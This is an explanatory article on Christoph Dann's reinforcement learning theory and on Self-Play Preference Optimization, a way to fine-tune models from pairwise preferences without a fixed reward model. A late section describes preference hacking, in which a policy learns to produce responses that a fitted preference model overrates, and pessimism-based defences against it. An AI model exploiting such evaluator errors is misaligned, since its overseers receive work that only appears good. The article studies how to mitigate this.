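# Christoph Dann and Self-Play Preference Optimization, an alternative to reward-model RLHF

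## Who is Christoph Dann, and what had he proved before turning to human preferences?

Christoph Dann is a research scientist at Google Research in Zurich. He works on reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most of his papers are theoretical analyses of how much trial and error a program needs and what can be guaranteed about its behaviour while it learns. Google Research's *Christoph Dann* page lists his focus as "fundamental questions in reinforcement learning" and efficient algorithms for decisions under uncertainty.

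Dann's work most directly relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, is *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which trains a program from comparisons of its behaviour without first fitting a model that scores each piece of behaviour. Gokul Swamy of Carnegie Mellon University, the first of the five authors, was a student researcher at Google for most of the project. Dann is the second author. SPO is based on no-regret learning, which belongs to the same body of theory as Dann's earlier results.

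Dann did his PhD in Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department under Emma Brunskill. He interned at Google with Lihong Li and Wei Wei in the summer of 2018, defended his thesis in September 2019 and joined Google Research the following month. The thesis, *Strategic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, is dated 2020. In 2022 he, Chen-Yu Wei and Julian Zimmert won the best paper award at the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference for an algorithm that copes with an adversary who tampers with the rewards and the environment's responses. The extra loss grows only in proportion to the amount of tampering, which need not be known in advance.

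### Policies, returns and regret

Theorists usually study a small model world in which an agent is in one of S states, picks one of A actions, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to another state, partly by chance. After H steps (the horizon), the episode ends and a new one begins. Dann's papers repeatedly use a medical example, in which each patient is an episode, the state is the patient's condition, and the actions are treatments.

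A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its actions. The return of a policy is the total reward it earns in an episode on average. In episode k, the optimality gap Δ_k is the best achievable return minus the return of the policy that the agent used. Regret after T episodes is the sum of the gaps:

R(T) = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T

The agent observes only the rewards it collects, not these gaps, so it has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they are good. Some regret is therefore unavoidable, and performance can drop sharply in the middle of learning, when the agent enters a part of the environment it hasn't explored.

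### Counting mistakes at every tolerance

Theorists had two main ways to measure this. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number N_ε of episodes with a gap above ε stays below some polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). A regret bound caps R(T). In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) showed that both kinds of bound allow behaviour that a hospital would not accept.

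An algorithm can meet a PAC bound and still fall more than ε/2 short of the best policy in every episode, forever. This can happen in practice because many PAC algorithms deliberately stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best. Regret bounds have a different weakness. Even the best ones grow with T, roughly as √T, so they always allow more loss. An algorithm could play the best policy except when the bound has grown by another ε, and then play a policy that is ε worse. It would stay within the bound while making infinitely many mistakes. These mistakes can be as bad as the environment permits, provided they become rare enough.

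A PAC bound of order 1/ε² can be converted into a regret bound of order T^(2/3) at best, and only for a T matched to the chosen ε. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 at a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a bound of order √T. No conversion exists from a regret bound to a PAC bound.

Their remedy, Uniform-PAC, counts mistakes at all tolerances together. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC for δ if

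P( there is an ε > 0 with N_ε > F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ)) ) ≤ δ

where F is a polynomial. The change from ordinary PAC is that ε now sits inside the probability. Nobody names a tolerance beforehand, so the algorithm has no point at which it may stop improving.

The paper's Theorem 3 has three consequences when F is of order C₁/ε + C₂/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap goes to zero as the number of episodes grows. The ordinary PAC bound holds for every ε. Regret is at most of order √(C₂T) + max(C₁, C₂) for all T, again up to logarithmic factors.

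Steier (2025), an independent researcher, explains the regret bound with an integral in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. The sum of the gaps equals the integral, from ε = 0 to ε = H, of the number of episodes with a gap above ε. That number is at most T and also at most N_ε. If N_ε is at most C/ε², the two limits are equal at ε = √(C/T). Tolerances below that value contribute at most T × √(C/T) = √(CT) to the integral, and those above it contribute at most √(CT) more. A PAC bound at a single ε gives N_ε for only that tolerance, so the regret rate it implies is worse.

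The regret guarantee holds only with probability at least 1 − δ. Dann and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can combine a finite PAC bound at small ε with slowly growing *expected* regret, even when choosing between just two slot machines. To keep expected regret low, the agent must keep testing the worse-looking machine forever, in case early bad luck misled it, but to meet a PAC bound it must eventually stop. A Uniform-PAC algorithm meets a PAC bound at every ε, so it must stop too, which leaves a small chance, not covered by the regret guarantee, that it settles on the wrong machine for good.

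### How UBEV meets the definition

No existing algorithm was Uniform-PAC, so Dann and colleagues built one called UBEV, for "upper bounding the expected next state value". For every combination of state, action and time step, UBEV records how often it has occurred, the average reward, and which states came next. Before each episode, it plans backwards from the last step. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's average reward and to the estimated value of what comes next, caps the results at the highest values possible, and picks the action with the largest total. Then it runs the episode and updates its records. Actions with little data get larger bonuses, so UBEV is more likely to try them. If an action turns out not to be good, the data from trying it shrinks its bonus.

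Other algorithms had used the same principle, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. What UBEV changes is the size of the bonus. For a combination observed n times, the basic width is

φ = √( (2 ln ln max(e, n) + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n )

which shrinks like √(log log n / n). Earlier algorithms with good regret bounds, such as UCBVI, used widths of order √(log T / n), with T the number of episodes so far. Consider an action that the agent has given up on. Its n stands still while log T creeps upward, so its bonus grows until the agent tries it again, and this happens in every state without end. Infinitely many mistakes are built in. UBEV's width depends on n alone, and stays put while the agent leaves an action alone.

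The rate comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average can stray from its true mean over an infinite sequence. No bound that holds at every sample size can shrink faster. At a million observations, ln ln n is about 2.6, compared with about 13.8 for ln n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, UBEV's regret is at most of order

H² (√(SAT) + S³A²)

leaving out logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the steps per episode and T the episodes. The matching count of episodes worse than ε is of order SAH⁴/ε² when ε is small. Dann and colleagues showed that at most a factor of H separates this from the best possible, and according to Steier later work settled the right order at SAH³/ε².

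With 50 states and three actions, the lower-order S³A² term exceeds a million, and √(SAT) overtakes it only after about eight billion episodes. The bound is therefore far too loose to predict performance in any realistic run. The evidence that UBEV learns at a sensible speed comes from a brief simulation on random worlds with 5, 50 and 200 states, three actions and ten steps. There it learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differed essentially only in the width of its bonus.

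### Policy certificates

A Uniform-PAC algorithm limits how many patients will get poor treatment, but a doctor who relies on it can't tell whether the next patient will be one of them. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Policy Certificates*, partly during Dann's internship at Google. They proposed that before each episode the algorithm should output its policy and two certificates. The return certificate is an interval that contains the policy's expected return. The optimality certificate ε_k is an upper bound on the gap Δ_k. If ε_k is too large, a physician can choose the treatment instead, or a company can charge less for an automated service whose quality it can't guarantee.

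The formal definition prevents an algorithm from satisfying this by giving an interval from 0 to H every time. With probability at least 1 − δ, all certificates in all episodes must be correct, and for every threshold ε, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε must stay below a fixed bound. Since the true gap never exceeds the certificate, limiting large certificates also limits large gaps, which gives the algorithm a Uniform-PAC guarantee and a regret bound. A weaker version of the definition limits only the running total of the certificates.

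The certificates themselves come almost free with an optimistic algorithm, which already computes an upper estimate of the best achievable return. The new algorithm, ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates), also computes a lower estimate of the return of the policy it is about to use. It subtracts a bonus for uncertainty where the upper estimate adds one. Provided that both estimates hold,

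lower estimate ≤ return of the policy ≤ best return ≤ upper estimate

so the gap can't be larger than the distance between the two ends. If the upper estimate is 8.5 and the lower one 7, the policy is at most 1.5 short of the best, and ORLC outputs exactly that difference.

The lower estimate is harder to justify. Standard results on averages apply to the best policy's value because it is fixed, but they fail for the current policy because the agent derives that policy from the same data it uses to evaluate it. The usual workaround is to bound the error in the whole estimated table of transitions, which widens the interval by a factor of about √S. Dann and colleagues instead built the lower estimate around the best policy's value, then allowed for the difference between the best policy and the current one. The distance between the upper and lower estimates at the next step already bounds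 that difference.

This distance, unlike the true gap, is something the agent can compute, so they also used it to tighten the exploration bonus. The number of episodes in which ORLC outputs a certificate above ε is at most of order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

up to logarithms. For small ε, no algorithm can improve on that order in their setting. The leading term of the regret bound drops from UBEV's √(SAH⁴T) to √(SAH²T). Some of this gain, perhaps a factor of √H, comes from a simpler setting in which the world's dynamics do not change from step to step within an episode.

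Their main experiment used a second algorithm for worlds that vary with a context, such as a patient's background or the reason for a customer's call. The simulated world had 10 states, 40 actions, five steps per episode and a context of ten numbers. Halfway through the four million episodes, the researchers changed which contexts tended to appear. The true gap and the certificates both jumped, and their correlation over the whole run was 0.94. This is good evidence that certificates can warn when the gap grows, but weaker evidence that they are tight, because a certificate several times too large could correlate just as well. The theory is also weaker with contexts, because this algorithm satisfies only the running-total version of the definition. The researchers proved that it can keep issuing large certificates forever, at longer and longer intervals.

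Steier's survey uses certificates to decide when a policy can be deployed. The current policy stays in use only while its certificate is below the tolerance, and checks continue because a rise can be a sign that conditions have changed. In an illustrative example, a policy for a small grid world first fails a separate check on whether the data cover the situations it will meet. It passes after 200 more episodes aimed at the gaps, and is then deployed with a certificate of 0.12, below the tolerance of 0.15.

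A certificate concerns the average return, so a policy with a good certificate can still do very badly for a particular patient. The proofs also apply only to environments that are small enough to list in a table or that depend linearly on known features. Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary neural-network features can create misleading confidence. Dann and his co-authors left continuous states and methods that don't build a model of the environment to future work.

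Some of Dann's later work at Google relaxed such assumptions. One abstract on his Google Research page deals with learning when possibly none of the available policies is close to optimal, though the regret bounds can grow exponentially with the rank of the problem, a measure of its hidden complexity. Another gives conditions under which crude exploration, such as occasionally acting at random, is good enough. Practitioners often choose such methods for their simplicity.

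### When nobody supplies a reward

All these guarantees take the reward as given. In another abstract, Dann and his co-authors note that designing a reward in practice typically takes several rounds of writing one, training on it and revising. They studied giving the agent several candidate rewards at once. The agent can then learn faster than with any single candidate, as long as the candidates agree on the best policy. For one-step problems, they also showed that the agent learns a policy that is good across all the candidates even when the candidates disagree.

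People struggle to write down even one adequate reward for a task like answering a question helpfully, but find it much easier to pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices and has become a leading technique for fine-tuning large language models. In this setting, the policy is the model's distribution over responses, and an episode is one complete response to a prompt.

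Swamy and colleagues describe the standard pipeline as a two-stage procedure. Developers first collect pairs of responses with the preferred one labeled, and use them to train a reward model, which is a network that gives each response a single score. It is trained to score the preferred response higher. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

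The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking from paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, the formula implies that A beats C about 88% of the time, whether or not anyone has compared A with C.

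The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning on the fitted scores, so return, gap and regret have their usual meaning but are measured in those scores. Even if someone could compute a policy certificate for a language model, it would limit only how far the model falls short on the reward model's scale. It would not cover any mismatch between that scale and what people prefer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, but it still assumes that a score underlies them, and that score is implicit in the policy.

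## How does SPO learn from preferences without a reward model?

In SPO, the agent generates several trajectories and a judge compares them in pairs. Each trajectory's reward is how well it does against the others, not a fixed score from a reward model. Swamy and colleagues dropped fixed scores because some preferences can't be ranked on any scale, and because when raters are evenly split, a trivial difference in score can decide whose preferences the policy serves.

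### Preferences that run in a circle

A single scale cannot represent some preferences. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Such intransitive preferences can arise even when each rater is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give the classic example, the Condorcet paradox, in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. A third of the raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. RLHF pools raters this way when it trains one reward model on many people's choices.

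Liu and colleagues proved that, ties aside, a set of scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no such circle. The result doesn't depend on the formula that links scores to choices, so replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula would not help.

It is harder to say how often circles occur. In a simulation with three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings produced one. Liu and colleagues proved that with many responses, at least one circle is almost certain if raters draw their rankings at random from a model in which no response is overwhelmingly better than another. But a circle among mediocre responses may do little harm. In one of their examples, three responses form a circle and a fourth beats them all. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those numbers still ranks the fourth first.

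### Small gaps in score

The other objection concerns two responses that split the raters evenly. Their scores should be equal, but limited data or imperfect training will usually leave one slightly ahead. A policy that maximizes the score then produces that response almost every time, even though half of the raters prefer the other.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this effect. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If two responses start out equally likely and r is 0.05 higher for one of them, that response gets 73% of the probability when β is 0.05 and more than 99% when β is 0.01. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty only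 counteracts. If so, removing the reward model is not enough to prevent collapse.

### The Minimax Winner

Swamy and colleagues instead look for a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats. They describe this as a zero-sum game between two policies, p and q. Each policy produces a trajectory, and a judge compares the two. The payoff to p is P(p, q), the preference function averaged over the trajectories that the two policies produce, and the payoff to q is −P(p, q).

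The Minimax Winner is the policy with the best worst case, or formally a p that attains

max over p of min over q of P(p, q)

A policy can always tie by copying its opponent, so this value is zero. The Minimax Winner therefore wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any opponent. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues call it a von Neumann winner, because von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. In the Condorcet paradox, the Minimax Winner produces each of the three responses a third of the time.

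A less symmetrical example, which Swamy and colleagues use in a proof, has these preferences:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2/5 | −1 |
| b | −2/5 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Since the preference function is twice the probability of winning, minus one, a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The Minimax Winner plays a, b and c with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Its average score is zero against every option:

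- against a: 5/12 × 0 + 5/12 × (−2/5) + 1/6 × 1 = 0
- against b: 5/12 × 2/5 + 5/12 × 0 + 1/6 × (−1) = 0
- against c: 5/12 × (−1) + 5/12 × 1 + 1/6 × 0 = 0

Consistent raters could not produce this table. If they all preferred b to c and c to a, they would all prefer b to a as well. But dividing every entry by 2.4 leaves the Minimax Winner unchanged, and 24 consistent raters can produce the scaled table. Ten would rank the options b > c > a, seven a > b > c, and seven c > a > b.

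Adding exact copies of an option can change which option has the best average record or the most pairwise wins, but Dudík and colleagues point out that it does not affect the guarantee of the Minimax Winner, also called the von Neumann winner. This is useful because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, though Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that near-copies can still shift the result.

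Their survey also covers a guarantee about raters' average satisfaction. Suppose each rater has private scores between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a sharpness s that sets how reliably the rater picks the higher-scoring response. When s is large, the best possible policy gives raters at most about s/2 times the average satisfaction that the Minimax Winner gives them. No rule that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller factor. For a policy that maximizes a fitted reward, the worst-case factor is at least about s and has been proven to be at most of order s².

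None of this protects a minority when there is a clear majority. Liu and colleagues proved that if one response beats every other by majority vote, the equilibrium always produces that response. The Minimax Winner also does little for the evenly split raters in the second objection. If they are exactly tied, every mixture of the two responses qualifies, including one that ignores half of the raters, and if 51% prefer one response, only that response qualifies. The Minimax Winner's advantage over a reward model is therefore in handling circular preferences.

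*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case with more at stake. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. If those two kinds of content are the only options, the Minimax Winner also leaves out the grant information.

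### Why one player is enough

A standard way to solve a zero-sum game is to run two no-regret algorithms against each other and average their policies over time. Dudík and colleagues did this with two copies of one algorithm. With neural networks, this adversarial training is often unstable, and two large models use twice as much memory as one. Swamy and colleagues proved that the second player is unnecessary.

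Let p_t and q_t be the two players' policies in round t. If the first player switched to a policy p, its loss would be −P(p, q_t). If the second player switched to p, its loss would be P(p_t, p). The preference function is anti-symmetric, meaning that swapping its inputs flips its sign, so the second player's loss equals −P(p, p_t). Both players therefore face the same losses when p_t and q_t are the same. If they run copies of the same algorithm from the same starting policy, and the copies share any random numbers they use, they make the same first update and face the same losses in the next round. Their policies stay identical in every later round for the same reason, so only one copy is needed.

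The remaining player runs a no-regret algorithm on the loss

ℓ_t(p) = −P(p, p_t)

Theorem 2.3 shows that after T rounds, the average of SPO's policies is a 2·Reg(T)/T-approximate Minimax Winner, where Reg(T) is the algorithm's regret. A policy always ties with itself, so the algorithm's total loss is zero. Its regret is therefore the highest total that any fixed policy could have scored against p_1, …, p_T, which is T times that policy's score against their average. So no policy can beat the average by more than Reg(T)/T. The factor of 2 appears because the definition of an approximate equilibrium adds both players' shortfalls.

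SPO needs the no-regret property because each round's losses depend on the player's latest policy, so the guarantee has to hold for any sequence of losses. For Hedge, a common algorithm that adjusts probabilities exponentially, regret over T rounds grows like √T, so the approximation error shrinks like 1/√T. In a one-step problem with three options, the paper's bound implies that after 10,000 rounds no option wins more than about 52% of its comparisons with the average policy.

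The error after T rounds can shrink faster, at a rate of order 1/T up to logarithmic factors, when one policy clearly beats the rest. The simplest version of this result requires that the best policy beat every other by more than some margin Δ and that no other pair differ by more than Δ. Hedge then reduces the probability of the inferior policies exponentially, and the error is of order |Π|/(ΔT), where |Π| is the number of policies.

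This rate requires more than a reward function that explains the preferences, although the paper presents that as sufficient. Bradley–Terry preferences come from a reward function but can still fail the condition, because the runner-up may beat a very poor option by more than the best option beats the runner-up. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of policies, which makes it uninformative for a language model.

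### A reward that moves with the policy

The single-player loss can also be read as a reward. In round t, a trajectory's reward is its average preference over trajectories from the current policy:

r_t(ξ) = average of P(ξ, ξ′), with ξ′ drawn from p_t

Hedge multiplies each option's probability by e^(η·r_t), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the results to add up to one. The table below applies this to the example above, starting from a uniform policy with η = 1. Each cell lists the values for a, b and c in that order.

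| Round | Policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.20, 0.20, 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.27, 0.40, 0.33 | −0.17, 0.22, −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.22, 0.49, 0.28 | −0.09, 0.19, −0.27 |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.59, 0.21 | 0.02, 0.13, −0.39 |

The raters' preferences don't change, but c's reward falls from zero to −0.13 after a single step because the policy now produces b more often, and b beats c. As b becomes more common, a's reward rises because a usually beats b. By round 4 a's reward is positive, whereas a fixed reward model would have kept pushing the policy toward b.

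At the Minimax Winner all three rewards are zero, so they don't move the policy. But the current policy may not settle there and can keep circling it. Theorem 2.3 applies to the average policy over all rounds, with a learning rate small enough to keep regret low. Swamy and colleagues note that optimistic mirror descent, a different no-regret algorithm, would make the latest policy converge as well.

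### What RLHF and DPO do with the same preferences

The same table of preferences proves the paper's Theorem 2.4, that for some preferences neither reward-based RLHF nor DPO reaches the Minimax Winner. The starting policy in this example is uniform, so it can't be the cause of the failure.

For RLHF, the proof uses simplified rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*. The trained policy then plays *a* and *c* equally often, whereas the Minimax Winner plays *a* two and a half times as often as *c*. An actual Bradley–Terry fit gives scores of about −0.42, 0.42 and 0. The conclusion still holds with these scores, because the trained policy plays *a* less often than *c* at any penalty strength.

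The proof for DPO shows that the Minimax Winner has a higher loss than a uniform policy at every positive β, so DPO never selects it. DPO treats a policy's probabilities as implicit scores and penalizes the policy for giving the observed choices a low probability. A uniform policy has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on each of the three pairs, or 2.08 in total. With β = 1, the Minimax Winner's losses are 0.69 on a and b, 0.34 on b and c, and 1.25 on c and a, or 2.28 in total. In this example, DPO's best policy is the same as RLHF's with the actual Bradley–Terry scores, about (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) at β = 1.

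The paper calls b the "Copeland winner" and describes reward-based methods as akin to finding one. But its formula adds up each option's margins, a total usually called the Borda score. The scores are −0.6 for a, 0.6 for b and 0 for c. In the standard definition, given by Dudík and colleagues, a Copeland winner is the option with the most pairwise wins, and here all three options tie with one win each. The distinction matters because the Borda and Copeland winners overlapped only about 51% of the time in the preference matrices tested in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015).

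Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda scores. But Halpern and colleagues explain that many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority vote, which makes the fit rank options by Copeland's rule instead. That would give all three options in this example the same score and leave the policy uniform, which is not the Minimax Winner either.

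Theorem 2.4 applies to a reward fitted once. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF or DPO might approach the Minimax Winner on average if developers kept collecting comparisons from the current policy and refitting often enough.

### The algorithm in practice

The theoretical version of SPO updates a separate set of probabilities for every possible history of states and actions, which is impossible in large problems. The practical version wraps around an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and repeats these steps:

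1. Sample a trajectory from the current policy.
2. Compare it with each trajectory in a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100, and average the preferences.
3. Divide this average equally among the trajectory's steps.
4. Update the policy with a standard algorithm such as PPO or SAC, using these per-step rewards.
5. Add the new trajectory to the queue and remove the oldest.

The equal division in step 3 gives the learning algorithm a reward at every step of the trajectory, not only at the end. It doesn't change which policies are best, because the shares add up to the original reward. It can make a state's value harder to estimate, since each share depends on the whole trajectory, but it sped up learning considerably in the paper's control experiments.

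For language models, SPO samples k responses to the same prompt, with k at least 2, and rewards each with its average preference over the other k − 1. It doesn't use a shared queue, because comparing answers to different questions makes little sense. Four responses require six comparisons. A reward model can score one response at a time, so SPO requires more computation here, which the paper lists as a limitation.

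The practical version departs from Theorem 2.3 in several ways. The queue contains trajectories from slightly older policies, and PPO and SAC only approximate the no-regret update. The algorithm also returns the single policy that does best on validation data rather than the average of all policies. This is reasonable when one policy is clearly best, but when preferences are cyclic, there may be no best policy, and any single one may be far from the average that the theorem covers.

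### What takes the reward model's place

SPO still needs a judge to compare pairs of trajectories throughout training. People could do this in batches, comparing a set of pairs while the policy is frozen, and the theory still holds as long as the batches grow more slowly than √T. Otherwise the judge has to be a model, either a language model prompted to compare two outputs or a preference model trained on earlier human choices. With a preference model, developers still train a network on comparisons before reinforcement learning begins, as in standard RLHF, but the network takes two trajectories as input and returns a preference between them.

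Such a network can represent any preferences a reward model can, but it can also represent circular preferences only if its design allows them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one such design, the General Preference Model. If a judge instead scores each response separately and compares the scores, its preferences are always transitive, and SPO's Minimax Winner is the response with the highest score.

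A language model used as a judge may also produce circular preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes some of these to a model switching between several coherent orderings, which makes its pooled choices look inconsistent in the same way as those of a divided group of raters. SPO would treat these preferences exactly like circular preferences from people. Swamy and colleagues left the handling of uncertainty in learned preference functions to future work.

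SPO uses the averaged preference as a reward, which the paper calls a "policy-dependent reward model". As in standard RLHF, PPO or SAC receives a number for each step and updates the policy to increase the total. "Without a reward model" therefore means that SPO has no network that gives a trajectory the same score regardless of what it is compared with.

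## What did the SPO experiments show, and what did Dann study next?

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on three-option choice problems and simulated robots. A short program, not human raters, compared the trajectories, so the researchers could make the preferences circular, noisy or perfectly consistent. SPO handled circular preferences well and matched or beat a reward model when preferences were consistent. When the program gave random wrong answers, SPO sometimes did noticeably worse.

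The baseline was RLHF with a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard RLHF fits its reward model once, but the researchers kept refitting this one on new comparisons collected throughout training. SPO and the baseline used the same learning algorithm (PPO for discrete choices, SAC for robot control) and the same network sizes, and differed only in how they assigned rewards to trajectories. The baseline was probably harder to beat than standard RLHF would have been, because its performance consistently declined when the researchers froze its reward model partway through training.

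### Circular preferences

In the three-option problems, the raters fall into three groups, and each group cares about only one pair of options. Suppose 50% of raters care only that option 2 beats option 3, 30% only that 3 beats 1, and 20% only that 1 beats 2. The Minimax Winner then assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to options 1, 2 and 3, so each option's probability equals the share of raters who have no opinion about it.

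Swamy and colleagues varied the shares, ran each method for 50 million steps and averaged its choices over the whole run. SPO's average almost exactly matched the Minimax Winner, while the baseline usually settled on a single option. The researchers chose long runs to see where each method ends up, so the results don't measure speed.

The baseline refitted its reward model after every 16 policy updates. With less frequent refitting, the policy settled early on an arbitrary option. More frequent refitting, which in theory might bring a reward-based method closer to the Minimax Winner, made training unstable, though another implementation might avoid this instability.

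The other circular test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat plane. The program compared where two ants stood at the end of an episode. An ant lost to any ant in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so every direction lost to some other direction. Distance from the center also counted, up to 10. Nobody can compute the exact Minimax Winner here, but by symmetry it should choose all directions equally often and stay away from the center. During training, the ant's final position traced full circles with a radius of about 10 in all 10 runs.

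These circles emerged as the policy changed over millions of steps. A policy saved at one moment would probably favor some directions, and an ant slightly ahead of it could beat it. The ant test therefore supports the theorem about average policies more than it supports the practical version of SPO, which returns a single policy. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply, because the preference code printed in the paper is not quite anti-symmetric. If two ants both end up beyond the threshold, the code gives each of them the full score for distance.

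### Preferences that follow a true reward

The next test used a standard set of simulated control tasks in which the program always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. These conditions favor the baseline because a correct reward model exists and can attribute the reward to individual steps. SPO's reward here is based only on a trajectory's rank among recent ones, so a trajectory that beats 80 of the 100 in the queue gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. SPO still matched or beat the baseline with the same amount of simulator practice.

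SPO used 1 million comparisons in this test, and the baseline used 2.5 million. Swamy and colleagues did not try to minimize either number, so the difference is only weak evidence that SPO needs fewer. Both are also far more comparisons than most developers could ask people to make. At ten seconds each, a million comparisons would take one person about 2,800 hours.

SPO had a clearer advantage when the preferences depended on timing. The agent had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total for the last quarter of the episode below a limit. An agent that earned reward at a steady rate could collect at most four times the limit. To collect more, it had to earn reward faster early on and then slow down. SPO consistently learned to do this, while the baseline often struggled.

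The baseline's design partly explains the result. Its reward model scored each step using only the current state and action, then added up the scores, which makes it hard to express a rule about the last quarter. A reward model for language models takes the whole response as input and would not have this limitation.

### Wrong answers

Swamy and colleagues then made the program flip its answers at random to imitate disagreement among raters. SPO performed about as well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others.

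Random flips shrink all preferences by the same factor, so they leave the Minimax Winner unchanged, but they make each reward less reliable. If the program flips a fifth of its answers, a trajectory that beats 60 of the 100 in the queue gets an average reward of 0.12 instead of 0.20, with a random error of about 0.08. A reward model averages out some of this noise because it learns from many comparisons of many trajectories, whereas SPO scores each trajectory using only the comparisons that involve it.

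In the abstract, Swamy and colleagues describe SPO more favorably than this result supports. They credit it with "maintaining robustness" to stochastic preferences, and in the caption of the opening figure they call it more robust to noisy preferences than earlier work. The experiments support that description for circular preferences and for the timing rule, but not for noise. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that a learned model can help a lot when answers are noisy, and suggest that SPO might close the gap by learning a preference model during training.

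The experiments did not test this idea, and none involved language models, human raters or a preference model fitted to a fixed dataset. The lack of a fitted preference model matters because developers usually have a limited set of human comparisons and can't consult a reliable judge a million times.

### Preference hacking

A preference model fitted to a fixed dataset can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in the data. A policy trained against it may learn to produce those responses because the model overrates them. Dann and Alekh Agarwal, who both worked on SPO, addressed this problem with two other researchers in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025). They note that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is crude because it depends only on how far the policy moves, not on whether the preference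 model is reliable for the responses the policy now produces.

Their alternative is pessimism, which means judging the policy by whichever preference function is worst for it among those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. With reward models, this keeps the policy away from unfamiliar responses, because their worst-case scores are low, but with pairwise preferences it can push the policy toward them.

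Suppose the data show that response A always beats B but contain no comparisons with C. An opponent can choose C, and a pessimist has to assume that C beats A. The policy's best defense is to produce A half the time and C half the time, even though C's quality is unknown. If A always beats C, a policy that always produced A would win 75% of its comparisons with this one.

Gupta and colleagues therefore restrict the opponent to policies whose responses the data cover well. Leaving out the usual penalty, their objective is

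max over π of min over π′ in the covered set of min over p in the plausible set of p(π, π′)

where p(π, π′) is the probability that the response from π wins. In the example, the best policy now always produces A. If the true preference function is in the plausible set, the resulting policy wins at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε)

of its comparisons with any covered policy. Here ε limits how much two plausible preference functions can disagree, on average, about pairs like those in the data. The constant C sets how far a covered policy may depart from the data. With C = 4, for example, the covered set includes every policy that makes no response more than twice as likely as it was in the data. The guarantee is loose. With C = 4 and an average disagreement of one percentage point, it promises a win rate of only 10%, and the disagreement must fall to a hundredth of that before the promise reaches 46%.

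Pessimism also breaks the symmetry that lets SPO use a single player, because the worst-case preference function hurts one side of the game and helps the other. The practical algorithm, P3O (Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization), therefore trains two networks against each other, a form of the adversarial training that SPO was meant to avoid. The policy learns to win more comparisons with a moving average of its earlier versions, while the preference model learns to make the policy win fewer, under a penalty for departing from its original fit. A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model.

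### Tests on language models

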